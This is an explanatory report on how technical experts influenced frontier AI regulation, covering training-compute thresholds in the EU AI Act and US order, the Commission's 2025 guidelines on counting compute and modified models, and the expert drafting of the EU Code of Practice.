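# How technical experts shape AI regulation: the definition of frontier AI and the methods of risk assessment

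## What experts are asked to decide, and where they can take part

Frontier AI regulation is the set of laws and official guidance for the most capable general AI models, which companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic train on very large computer clusters. The European Union and California have both adopted such rules. Any such law has to specify which models it covers and how developers must assess the risks of those models. Legislators rarely settle these technical questions on their own. AI safety researchers, engineers, professional model testers and lawyers supply definitions, numbers and methods, some of which end up in the text.

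The terms for the most advanced AI models vary. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* lists "dual-use foundation models" in the American executive order of October 2023, "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" in the EU's AI Act, and "frontier models" among researchers and companies. These terms are not synonyms, but the people who chose them were all trying to identify roughly the same small group of models.

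### Counting training compute

Most of these rules set their threshold by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. The AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP, and California's law sets its threshold at 10^26.

Nobody counts the operations one by one. For a dense language model, which uses all of its parameters on every piece of text, engineers use an approximation:

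training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words or word fragments it learns from. The six comes from about two operations per parameter when a token passes forward through the network and about four more on the way back, when the training program works out how to adjust each parameter. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs

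6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP,

which is well over the European line and about a third of the way to the Californian one. The six is itself a rounded figure. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), a study of the carbon emissions from training, puts the factor typically between 5 and 8, which in this example gives anything from 3.0 to 4.8 × 10^25.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept this formula and also offer a second method based on hardware use. The developer multiplies the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that peak they reached, known as utilisation. In one of the guidelines' examples, an image model took 200,000 chip-hours at a peak of 300 trillion operations a second and 50% utilisation, or about 10^23 FLOP. Utilisation is the least certain of these inputs. *Thomson*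 (2026), a technical report on a family of language models, uses measured utilisation for each training stage and arrives at 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP for the largest model, about 2.2 times what a flat assumption of 30% would have given. Both figures are far below the 10^25 threshold, but for a developer close to it, the same choice could decide whether the extra duties apply. The Commission allows an error margin of 30% and expects developers to write down their assumptions.

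Another decision is which computation counts as training. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer that generates 100 private synthetic text samples and keeps the best ten must count the compute used to generate all 100. It may leave out the compute used for safety evaluations, for failed experiments, and for a larger "parent" model whose outputs train a smaller one, a technique called distillation. That last exclusion is large because the small model can inherit much of the parent's ability while its own count stays low.

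Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, gave the main reasons for using a compute threshold: it is simple and objective, a developer knows before training whether it will cross it, and anyone who can afford that much compute can probably afford to comply. They also named the main defect, which is that better algorithms get more capability from the same number of operations every year, so a fixed threshold becomes a less accurate measure of danger.

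Later critics have added to the list. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that every existing threshold regime counts only training compute, and that none attaches a duty to the compute a model uses while it answers, although developers can also increase capability by using more compute at that stage. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that regulators rely on figures the companies report themselves and have no independent technical means of checking them. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes that the law cover large AI developers rather than individual models. Someone would still have to define how large a developer must be to be covered.

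### Assessing the risks

Methods of risk assessment are less settled. Statutes set general duties. The AI Act, for example, requires providers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Specialists have to decide which tests count as an evaluation, who should run them, how hard testers must try to draw out abilities that a model does not show at first, and what result should stop a release.

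Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues proposed assessing whether a model has dangerous capabilities and whether its developer can control it, then letting outside experts examine the findings. They conceded that a full set of tests for this did not exist in 2023. Such assessment is difficult partly because users keep finding new abilities after a model's release. In a follow-up article also called *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung and Korinek (2024) note that OpenAI's GPT-3 had been widely available to researchers for nine months before anyone discovered that telling it to think step by step made it markedly better at solving problems, so an assessment on release day would have missed this ability.

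Two years later the gap had narrowed but not closed. In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission promised to take into account during enforcement that outside evaluators might at first use inconsistent methods, and to develop a common approach if necessary. Anyone who has the inputs can check a compute figure with simple arithmetic, but no comparable formula exists for telling a good risk assessment from a poor one. It therefore matters a great deal whose judgement goes into the documents that rank below the statute.

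### The layers of rules

Those documents form layers, and an expert's chance of changing something depends heavily on which layer it is in. The EU has the most elaborate set.

| Layer | Who writes it | Who has the last word | How quickly it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute (the AI Act) | The Commission proposes; Parliament and the Council of member states amend and adopt | Parliament and Council on the wording, the EU's Court of Justice on the meaning | Years for a new law, less for amendments |
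| Delegated act | The Commission, within a power the statute gives it | The Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | Months, including at least three for objections |
| Guideline | The Commission | The Commission on its own enforcement, the Court on what the law means | Weeks to months |
| Code of practice | Outside experts, with the AI Office as organiser | The Commission and the member states' AI Board on whether it is adequate; each company on whether to sign | Months |
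| Harmonised standard | Committees of the European standards bodies | The standards bodies on the text, the Commission on whether to give it legal effect | Usually years |

The AI Office in the table is the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service (Marcelin, 2026), describes guidelines and codes as "soft instruments" that shape how the Act works in practice.

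The 2025 guidelines are soft law that does not bind any company, and only the Court can interpret the Act with authority. But the Commission has announced that it will base its enforcement on them, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers' lawyers will therefore read the guidelines much as they read the law. The guidelines also add detail to the Act. The Act sets a threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations for training compute, one of its recitals includes the compute used to generate synthetic data in that total, and the guidelines extend this to synthetic samples the developer discarded.

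The processes differ in speed as well as authority. The Commission opened its consultation on the guidelines on 22 April 2025 and published the final text on 18 July, less than three months later. It can amend or withdraw the guidelines in light of experience or changes in technology. The Act itself took more than three years from proposal to entry into force. Legislators can move faster under pressure. The Commission proposed a package of amendments, the digital omnibus on AI, in November 2025, and it entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (*The National Law Review*, July 2026).

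American rules can appear and disappear even faster when the president alone makes them. The Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* calls the executive order of 30 October 2023 the first real-world example of a compute threshold. President Trump revoked the order when he took office in January 2025.

### Six ways in

The most open route is to answer a consultation, which requires no invitation, though officials don't have to act on the responses. The Commission's 2025 consultation document lists the concepts the guidelines were to clarify, including what a general-purpose model is and how to estimate its training compute (copy on the website of Open Future, a European digital-policy organisation, 2025). Outsiders had a month to respond.

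Fewer experts take part through appointed panels, but those who do can advise more regularly. Before the guidelines came out, the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, assembled a pool of experts to advise on how to classify models. The AI Act also creates a Scientific Panel, whose members the Commission picks for their technical knowledge, and an Advisory Forum with seats for industry, small firms, civil society and academia. Officials decide how to use the advice from both bodies.

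Drafters have more direct power over the wording, because they choose the sentences that everyone else then comments on. The Commission asked independent experts to write its Code of Practice for general-purpose models. Specialists also write the text in standards committees, but there each of them negotiates with many others. They usually join through a national standards body and often do the work on an employer's time.

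Governments also commission studies, and the main constraint on this work is that whoever commissions a study largely decides what it can find. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), for example, came from a working group that Governor Gavin Newsom had asked for advice. The group covered only frontier models because that was how it understood his request, and it left out AI's effects on jobs and the environmental effects of data centres.

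The remaining route is to work for the government, for instance in one of the institutes that Britain and the United States set up to test advanced models. Staff there can see material that companies would never send to a public consultation, but they answer to ministers or agency heads whose priorities may change. Outside experts also move into government. Dean Ball wrote his paper on entity-based regulation with Ketan Ramakrishnan before he joined the White House science office.

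### Telling influence from coincidence

It is easy to document that experts took part in a decision, but harder to show that they affected the outcome. Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, identifies three methods for measuring influence. Researchers can trace the steps from a group's demand to the decision, ask participants or observers who had influence, or compare what a group wanted with what it got (preference attainment). Although Dür studied lobby groups, and an expert on a panel may have no fixed demand, researchers face the same problem in proving that an expert had influence.

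A workable test of whether an expert shaped a particular rule has three conditions. The expert's proposal must have been on record before the decision, and the text must have changed afterwards in the direction of the proposal. The change must also be credited to the proposal, either by officials or in the drafts themselves.

Credit is required because an outcome can match an expert's request for many reasons. Other groups may have asked for the same thing, officials may have intended it all along, or the expert may have asked for what was already coming. Dür concludes that preference attainment alone probably overstates influence. Credit also has weaknesses, since lobbyists like to claim success and decision-makers like to deny being swayed. A statement that goes against the speaker's interest, or a draft that cites its source, is therefore stronger evidence than a participant's memoir.

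The combined test is strict and will miss some cases of influence. When an expert persuades a committee not to add a bad clause, the text shows no change, and advice given in private may leave no record at all. If a case fails the test, influence is unproven but may still have occurred.

A change in the Commission's guidelines shows how hard it can be to trace a decision to particular experts. *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the draft and final texts by the law firm Orrick, records that the consultation paper of April 2025 suggested a model might count as general-purpose from about 10^22 FLOP. The final text raised the threshold to 10^23. The Commission explains in a footnote that it dropped several of the small models it had first used as reference points because they came from academic groups or non-profits and served only research, so it judged them unrepresentative. Somebody outside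 the Commission may well have made the point about research models, but the guidelines alone do not show who, since the footnote names no respondent and the Commission elsewhere acknowledges the consultation, the Joint Research Centre's pool and "other experts" together.

### An early case: the 2023 white paper

The best-known early proposal by researchers for a legal category covering these models is a white paper by Anderljung and colleagues. It dates from July 2023, before the AI Act had its final text and before any compute threshold was in force. Its 24 authors came from universities, think tanks, a law firm and companies that such rules would cover. Two of the six lead authors worked at OpenAI and one at Google DeepMind. The paper warned that rules built on private-sector expertise could favour industry, and recommended detailed input from academia and civil society before any government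 acted on its proposals.

"Frontier AI Regulation" defined frontier models as highly capable foundation models, meaning models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks, that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. The definition includes the word "could" because the authors wanted duties to begin before anyone knew whether a given model was dangerous, since dangerous abilities can appear without warning. This made the category hard to apply, and they admitted it was too imprecise for regulation. Some of them would have preferred to define the frontier by novelty, for example as any model that uses more training compute than those already deployed.

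"Frontier AI Regulation" gives 10^26 FLOP as an example threshold in an appendix, but makes no "definite recommendation". It also raises the possibility of a blanket exemption below that figure, which it estimates would cover anyone spending less than roughly $100 million on compute. Less than four months after the paper was published, President Biden's executive order set its reporting threshold at 10^26 operations.

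The evidence shows only that the proposal was on record before the official text matched it. When Anderljung and Korinek discussed the order's threshold in January 2024, they called it a first step and did not present the number as their own. The white paper mentions 10^26 as an amount that would exceed any model trained up to then, so anyone looking for the next power of ten above existing systems could also have chosen that figure. Other people contributed to the order, too. In a hostile letter of September 2024 to Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND, Senator Ted Cruz alleged that RAND had an outsized role in drafting the section on AI safety (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). Matheny had acknowledged that RAND helped, while a spokesperson described the help as initial recommendations for some provisions. The white paper also quotes Matheny calling, before the order,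 for a licensing regime that would consider the amount of compute behind a model.

Anderljung and Korinek write that the white paper introduced the term "frontier" AI models, but a footnote in the white paper quotes a definition of "frontier AI" from an earlier paper, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* by Toby Shevlane and colleagues. The executive order used neither paper's definition and referred to dual-use foundation models instead.

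## The European Union's compute threshold and who can move it

Article 51 of the AI Act sets the EU's threshold at 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the figure in the revoked American order. The article is binding law and determines which general-purpose models carry systemic risk and are therefore subject to extra duties. There is little evidence that outside experts influenced the choice of number. They were more visibly involved in working out how to apply it, and several now want the Commission to change the threshold.

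### How Article 51 classifies a model

Under Article 51, a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the version on the Commission's website, calls for "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks" to establish whether a model has them. Because the definition is relative, the standard rises as the best models improve, and a model could in principle drop out of the class without changing.

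A test of that kind takes time, and researchers don't agree on how to run it. The Act therefore also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if the cumulative compute used to train it exceeds 10^25 FLOP, unless its provider shows otherwise. This total includes compute used for fine-tuning and other work to improve the model before release, as well as the main training run.

The provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, and can contest the classification at the same time. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, suitable evidence includes benchmark results and scaling laws, which are formulas that predict performance from model size, data and compute. The extra duties apply while the Commission considers the challenge. If the Commission has designated a model, its provider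 can ask for a reassessment after six months.

The law firm DLA Piper notes that the argument has to concern the model's capabilities. A provider can't escape the class by showing that it has made a dangerous model safe, because the Act requires safety measures for models in the class. The firm also expects providers to struggle with the burden of proof, since they may have to show that certain abilities have not emerged and will not emerge later.

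The Commission can also classify a model that falls below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It may do so on its own initiative or after a qualified alert, a formal warning from the Act's Scientific Panel. Under Annex XIII, as adopted in 2024, the Commission must consider the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the training compute, the kinds of input and output, and the results of capability tests, including how autonomous the model is and which tools it can use. It must also consider the number of registered end users and the model's impact on the EU market, which is presumed to be high once 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access.

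Article 51 gives the Commission the job of keeping the threshold current through delegated acts, which Parliament and the Council can block but can't rewrite. The Commission can change the number and add benchmarks or indicators, and Article 52 lets it update Annex XIII in the same way. A draft from the negotiations "empowered" the Commission to amend the threshold, but under the final text it "shall" do so when necessary for the threshold to reflect the state of the art. That is closer to a duty, although the Commission still judges when an amendment is necessary.

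### Where the number came from

The 10^25 figure entered the Act during the trilogues, the closed negotiations in which Parliament, the Council and the Commission settle a law's final wording. According to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, an analysis of the deal, whether to regulate foundation model developers at all was one of the most contentious and heavily lobbied topics in those talks.

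At least one group of outside experts had asked for a compute threshold. RCG, a Spanish-speaking research group on global catastrophic risks, suggested 10^24 FLOP in a position paper for the trilogues. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the compute behind AI models, listed only seven models above that level. RCG also noted that Parliament's draft already required developers to document their computing power, so a compute threshold could be added to that requirement. IAPP's *AI Act co-rapporteurs to pitch 'high-impact' criteria* reported that in November 2023 Parliament's two lead negotiators, Dragoș Tudorache and Brando Benifei, drafted four criteria for "high-impact" models with firm thresholds.

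By the start of December the talks had stalled. According to Stanford CRFM (2023), a university centre that studies foundation models, the Commission and the Spanish Council presidency favoured two tiers of rules, while France, Germany and Italy wanted "mandatory self-regulation". The compute threshold then appears in a negotiating draft of 6 December, the European Commission's *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023). The presumption is worded almost as it is in the final Article 51. The draft does not state who chose the figure or why.

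Some of the language around the threshold comes from AI safety research. A recital in the draft lists, among possible systemic risks, models that make copies of themselves and problems of control "relating to alignment with human intent". It attributes these concerns to unnamed "international approaches".

The negotiators kept the figure in the provisional deal they reached the next day, according to Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023), which relays a report by the news site Euractiv. Agence Europe's *After more than 32 hours of discussions* described the agreed approach as close to the Commission's proposed compromise between the Spanish presidency and the three large member states.

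At a press conference after the deal, the Commission indicated that it had chosen the threshold to include important generative models and left companies to work out whether theirs qualified, according to Techzine's *EU lets AI developers determine whether to comply*. On a later question-and-answer page, the Commission says the aim is to capture the most advanced models and that training one at the threshold costs tens of millions of euros. Neither explanation covers why the threshold is 10^25 rather than, for instance, 3 × 10^25. Even the experts hired by the Commission's science service to study the threshold wrote only that it was "likely" meant to match the most advanced models at the time of drafting.

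None of these documents identifies who proposed 10^25. RCG asked for a compute threshold before the decision, and the law included one, but it is ten times higher than the one RCG wanted, and nobody in these accounts credits the group. The draft of 6 December suggests that the figure most likely came through the Commission, but it is unclear who inside or outside the Commission supplied it.

### The Joint Research Centre's experts

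The role of outside experts is easier to trace after the December 2023 deal. The Joint Research Centre began an internal study, with help from two external experts, of the technical points in the Act that needed clarifying, and concluded that more scientific work was necessary. From September 2024 to June 2025 it ran a pool of 15 outside experts and worked closely with the AI Office. The experts commented on the Commission's draft guidelines during the public consultation and wrote six studies on compute thresholds, the definition of a general-purpose model, modified models, high-impact capabilities, safety benchmarks and reach.

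The Joint Research Centre (2025) announced the collection in October 2025, three months after the Commission published its guidelines. The experts' advice may have reached officials much earlier, since the AI Office worked with the pool throughout and gave feedback on drafts. That contact also makes the experts' influence harder to establish, because where a study agrees with Commission policy, officials may have steered the experts rather than been persuaded by them. Each study carries a notice that its contents are not the Commission's position.

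*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), the study that bears directly on Article 51, recommended raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP because 10^25 would capture too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. Erben and Negele wrote it with Lennart Heim, who had already published the main academic case for such thresholds, and Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI. They wanted the threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, roughly as many as a regulator could examine properly.

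They also proposed two ways to keep the threshold current. The Commission could review it twice a year with technical experts, or it could tie the threshold to the frontier, for example by setting it at one tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. If that run used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25. This would update the threshold automatically, but a developer's duties could then change because a competitor had trained a larger model.

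The guidelines let developers choose between the two methods of estimating training compute. Erben and colleagues recommended that developers report both estimates so that officials could look for discrepancies. They acknowledged that such advice dates quickly, and that their recommendations would probably have been different a year earlier.

Anyone else could reply to the consultation on the guidelines in April and May 2025. *The EU is asking for feedback on frontier AI regulation*, a post on an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, summarised the draft for possible respondents. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, supported compute "for now" as an imperfect measure. It preferred compute to the volume of training data, on the grounds that data quality matters more than quantity, and asked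 for an optional route based on capabilities. The guidelines kept compute as the main indicator, but the Commission had already proposed this, so it is not evidence that the submission influenced them.

### When a modified model counts as a new one

Companies constantly modify their own models and those of others. If a modified model counts as a new one, whoever modified it may become its provider and take on a provider's duties. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), another study from the pool, looks for a technical way to decide when a modified model counts as new. It acknowledges that there is no objective point at which this happens. It sets out how to measure the change in a model's behaviour and leaves policymakers to decide how much change is enough.

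The AI Act already defines "substantial modification" for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. That definition depends partly on the system's intended purpose, and a general-purpose model has none, so the definition can't simply be reused for these models. The paper instead sorts alterations by whether they can change the model's behaviour. Running the same model on different chips can't, provided that the outputs are identical. Better prompts and access to tools may improve results but don't change the underlying model. Fine-tuning changes the model, as do unlearning (removing knowledge), pruning (cutting out parts of the network) and quantisation (storing the parameters with less numerical precision).

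The method they prefer compares capability profiles. Testers give the original and the altered model tasks of graded difficulty and record the level each one reaches in four cognitive domains. Each model then has a list of four numbers, and the distance between the lists measures the change. The authors chose the L1 distance, which adds up the absolute differences:

d(original, altered) = |difference in domain 1| + … + |difference in domain 4|

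Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model scores (3, 4, 2, 5). One company's fine-tuning raises it to (4, 4, 2, 5), an L1 distance of 1. Another company then takes it to (4, 5, 3, 5), a further distance of 2. The total distance from the original is 3, the sum of the two steps. A measure of only the largest single change would give 1 for each step and still 1 for the whole, so a series of small alterations could transform a model without registering as a large change. L1 distances add up this way only if the alterations do not undo each other. If the second company had simply reversed the first one's improvement, the total distance would be zero, which seems right because the model would be back where it started.

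The alternative is to compare the two models' answers question by question. For this the authors turned to a measure called CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probability Agreement), which Goel and colleagues published in 2025. It uses multiple-choice tests and the probability that each model assigns to each option:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach by chance. If two models each give the correct option an average probability of 80% on questions with four options, they would agree by chance on the correct answer with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and on the same wrong answer with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 1/3 ≈ 0.013, for a total of about 0.653. If testers observe an agreement of 0.90, CAPA is (0.90 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.71. A value of 1 means the models always choose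 the same option with full confidence, and 0 means they agree no more than two independent models would.

The two measures can give opposite results. If an altered model gets different questions right but performs just as well overall, CAPA falls and its profile stays the same. If it answers nearly everything as before but improves sharply on the hardest questions, CAPA barely changes and its profile rises. Pacchiardi and colleagues favoured profiles because the Act defines general-purpose models by their breadth, and because testers could reuse the results they already need to decide whether a model is general-purpose.

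The profile records what a model can do but not what it tends to do, a gap its authors acknowledged and left for future work. Fine-tuning a model to stop refusing dangerous requests, for example, might leave all four numbers unchanged.

Testing every altered model would be a lot of work, so the study also considers proxies: the money, compute or data used for the alteration, or some other measure of its strength. But these proxies relate to behaviour differently for each technique. Some fine-tuning methods achieve a similar effect with far less compute than others, and removing a skill is much easier than adding one. For quantisation, the study found that the only usable measure was the strength of the quantisation itself.

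They therefore proposed experiments before anyone set a threshold. Researchers would pick a technique, apply it at several strengths to several models, and measure how much each model's profile changed. For example, they would quantise models such as GPT-2 and LLaMA-7B to 8, 6 and 4 bits. If a proxy predicted the change in profile well enough, regulators could translate a limit on behavioural change into a limit on the proxy. The study does not report any results from these experiments.

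### The one-third rule

Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. In the study's terms, this is a proxy, and the guidelines set a limit for it before anyone had run the experiments that would justify one. The one-third figure does not appear in the study. The guidelines' underlying standard, a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, sounds more like the study's, but they do not require a capability profile.

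The model in the earlier example, with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, needed 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, a third of which is 1.2 × 10^25. The table shows how much compute three modifications of this model would need, using the formula 6 × parameters × tokens.

| Further training | Compute used | Share of the original | New model under the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion tokens | 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP | 0.007% | No |
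| 3 trillion tokens | 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP | 20% | No |
| 6 trillion tokens | 1.44 × 10^25 FLOP | 40% | Yes |

When a company retrains all of a model's parameters, the number of parameters cancels out, so the rule in effect applies if the company used more than a third as many tokens as the original developer. Few companies could afford that for a large model. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the AI Office assumed during the consultation that no existing modification would bring a company within the rule for systemic-risk models.

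For those models, the consultation draft set the limit at a third of the 10^25 threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, whatever the size of the original. The final rule is more lenient for any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The second modification in the table, for example, exceeds the draft limit but not the final one. The final guidelines still use the fixed figure when a modifier can neither find out nor estimate the original's training compute, so a company that lacks this information faces a lower limit than one that has it.

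DLA Piper objects that fine-tuning has already changed the capabilities of openly available models quickly, with little data and far less than a third of the original compute. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on post-training, the stage that improved the model's reasoning. That is a quarter of the compute used for the rest of the training. DeepSeek did both stages itself, so the rule for outside modifiers did not apply. If another company had done the post-training on DeepSeek's base model, it would have produced one of the best-known reasoning models of 2025 while staying below the one-third limit. Whether that company became a provider would then have depended on the Commission's case-by-case judgement.

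### The argument over compute

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) is the fullest academic defence of training compute as a criterion. Heim and Koessler call it the most suitable measure currently available for identifying models that deserve scrutiny. They argue that it correlates with capability and risk, and that outsiders can in principle verify it. Like Anderljung and colleagues before them, they also value that a developer can quantify it early. This timing matters a great deal to regulators because benchmark scores are available only after training.

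Training compute correlates with capability, but how strongly depends on the measure. In a study of 231 language models that Erben and colleagues cite, models trained with more compute tended to have lower error in predicting the next word. Compute only weakly predicts average performance across many tasks, and is a poor guide to performance on any single task. This considerably weakens the presumption when the concern is a particular ability, such as helping someone build a weapon.

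The oldest objection to a fixed compute threshold is that algorithmic progress makes models below it more capable every year. Erben and colleagues reply that companies have tended to put the efficiency gains into still larger models, so the biggest training runs continue to produce the leading ones. This reply works if the threshold is meant to identify the leading models, but not if it is meant to catch every model above a certain level of danger. For that purpose, the threshold ought to come down over time.

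Much of the disagreement about the right number is about that choice of purpose. The Act's text favours targeting the most advanced models, since it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with them and requires the Commission to keep the threshold in line with the state of the art. But a model that could help someone carry out a serious cyberattack does not become harmless when a better one comes out. Erben and colleagues say that society may adapt to a capability, for instance by using other AI models for defence, and give this as one reason to raise the threshold. How quickly society adapts is an empirical question, and they admit that the relationship between capabilities and systemic risk is poorly understood.

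DeepSeek provided a concrete example of the efficiency objection in early 2025. A speaker quoted by Pinsent Masons said that many models had probably crossed the threshold, while DeepSeek had reached frontier capabilities with less compute. The speaker concluded that the Commission should adjust the threshold and supplement it with benchmarks. Raising the threshold would reduce the number of models it covers, but it would also let more of the capable models trained with less compute fall below it.

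Distillation causes a related problem because it can produce a capable model with a low compute count. Erben and colleagues propose counting by default all computation that directly contributes to updating the released model's parameters, with exceptions under stated criteria. They warn that any such definition gives developers an incentive to look for designs that technically comply but keep computation out of the count.

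A newer objection is that the threshold doesn't count the compute that reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 use while they answer. Erben and colleagues accept that this has weakened the link between training and capability, but reply that extensive initial training still seems to be a prerequisite for the techniques that produce reasoning models. That was a fair description of the industry in 2025, but it could quickly stop being true, as their footnote about changing recommendations suggests.

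Their general answer to these objections is that the threshold doesn't need to be perfect, because the Commission can designate a dangerous model that falls below it. Whether this is enough depends on how actively the Commission uses that power. Someone has to notice the model, test it and make a case that will survive a challenge from the provider, whereas the presumption applies without any of this. Compute figures are also easier to dispute than they seem. Erben and colleagues doubt that regulators could fully verify developers' figures without new legal powers or international agreements, in part because it is unclear whether the Act lets officials demand data from cloud companies. The threshold will probably work well as a first filter, with the Commission relying more on designation each year.

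### The review of the threshold

The number of models above the threshold has grown from a handful. In February 2025 the legal news service LexisNexis listed three that Epoch AI placed above 10^25 FLOP: OpenAI's o1, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Large 2 from the French company Mistral. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported Epoch's July 2025 count of models above 10^23 FLOP, the lower level that the guidelines use as an indicator of whether a model is general-purpose at all. Epoch found at least 201 models above that level and another 126 that might be.

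Growth of this kind was predictable. Training compute for notable models increased four- to fivefold each year between 2018 and 2024, according to figures in the study by Erben and colleagues. At that rate, it grows tenfold in 17 to 20 months, so a threshold that matched the frontier in December 2023 would have been about ten times too low by mid-2025. The experts' recommendation of 10^26 implies a similar gap.

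France and Germany pressed for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their companies, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and one of the most prominent researchers to warn of AI risks, also supported a revision. The Commission planned to brief the member states in September 2025 and preferred to keep the matter separate from its wider effort to simplify digital rules. If the Commission raises the threshold, it will be hard to tell whether the experts' advice or pressure from France and Germany influenced the decision, since both favor an increase.

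In February 2026 the Commission listed the review among its priorities for the year, according to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). A measure on procedures for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models was first on the list. The Commission had put the criteria for systemic risk among its "de-prioritised" items, though it was unclear whether this ruled out action during the year. This order is awkward if designation under those criteria is meant to make up for the compute threshold's weaknesses.

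Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that two months later the Commission had still not committed to a new number, although experts and governments had urged one and tens of models looked likely to pass the old one within months. The digital omnibus did not change the figure. The consolidated text of the Act as at 27 July 2026 still has 10^25 in Article 51, and that threshold was in place when the Commission gained its power to fine providers six days later. Because of the three-month period for objections, any new figure adopted after that date would not normally take effect before the end of October 2026.

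## Independent experts as drafters: the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

Once a model crosses the EU's compute threshold, its provider has to meet the extra duties in Article 55 of the AI Act. The article lists these duties in four short points without describing a method for assessing risk. That method is in the safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which applies only to models with systemic risk. The Code's other two chapters, on transparency and copyright, apply to every provider of a general-purpose model. Thirteen outside experts led the drafting of the Code between October 2024 and July 2025, and they had far more direct control over the wording than the experts who advised on the threshold.

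### Three drafts in nine months

The AI Office called for participants on 30 July 2024, and nearly 1,000 took part in the online opening meeting on 30 September, according to the European Commission's web page *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. A public consultation that closed in September drew 427 submissions. The participants worked in four groups: one on transparency and copyright, one on assessing systemic risk, one on technical ways to reduce it, and one on governance inside the companies. Each group had its own chairs, who wrote the text and revised it after every round of comments.

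| Version | Published | Comments due | Time to comment | Written submissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 28 November 2024 | 14 days | 354 |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 15 January 2025 | 27 days, over the Christmas holidays | 336 |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | 30 March 2025 | 19 days | About 480 (estimate) |
| Final text | 10 July 2025 | | | |

On a later question-and-answer page, the European Commission gives totals of over 1,400 participants, 40 workshops and more than 1,600 written submissions. If the submissions total includes the original consultation, subtracting the earlier rounds gives an estimate of about 480 submissions for the third draft, the final round.

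The Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the Code. The European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) announced the third draft for the week of 17 February, but that draft came out three weeks late, and the final text came out ten weeks after the Act's deadline. Companies then had 23 days to study it before the rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August.

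Ordinary participants could attend working group meetings, question the chairs, vote in interactive polls and send written comments through a survey, but no participant could vote on the text itself. The survey was open only to participants and official observers. Anyone else could read the drafts and publish an opinion, as Miles Brundage, a policy researcher formerly at OpenAI, did on his blog.

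### The thirteen drafters

The AI Office chose the chairs and vice-chairs from independent experts who had put themselves forward. According to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), it selected them for expertise, experience and independence, and for a balance of gender and geography. Independence included having no financial interests in the matter, a condition that would have excluded the company employees who co-wrote the 2023 white paper on frontier AI regulation.

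It did not exclude Markus Anderljung, the paper's first author, who became a vice-chair of the governance group. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired that group. Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical mitigation, and Matthias Samwald, an AI researcher in Vienna, chaired the group on risk assessment. AI safety researchers were therefore well represented among the nine people responsible for the safety chapter. The other four drafters wrote the chapters on transparency and copyright.

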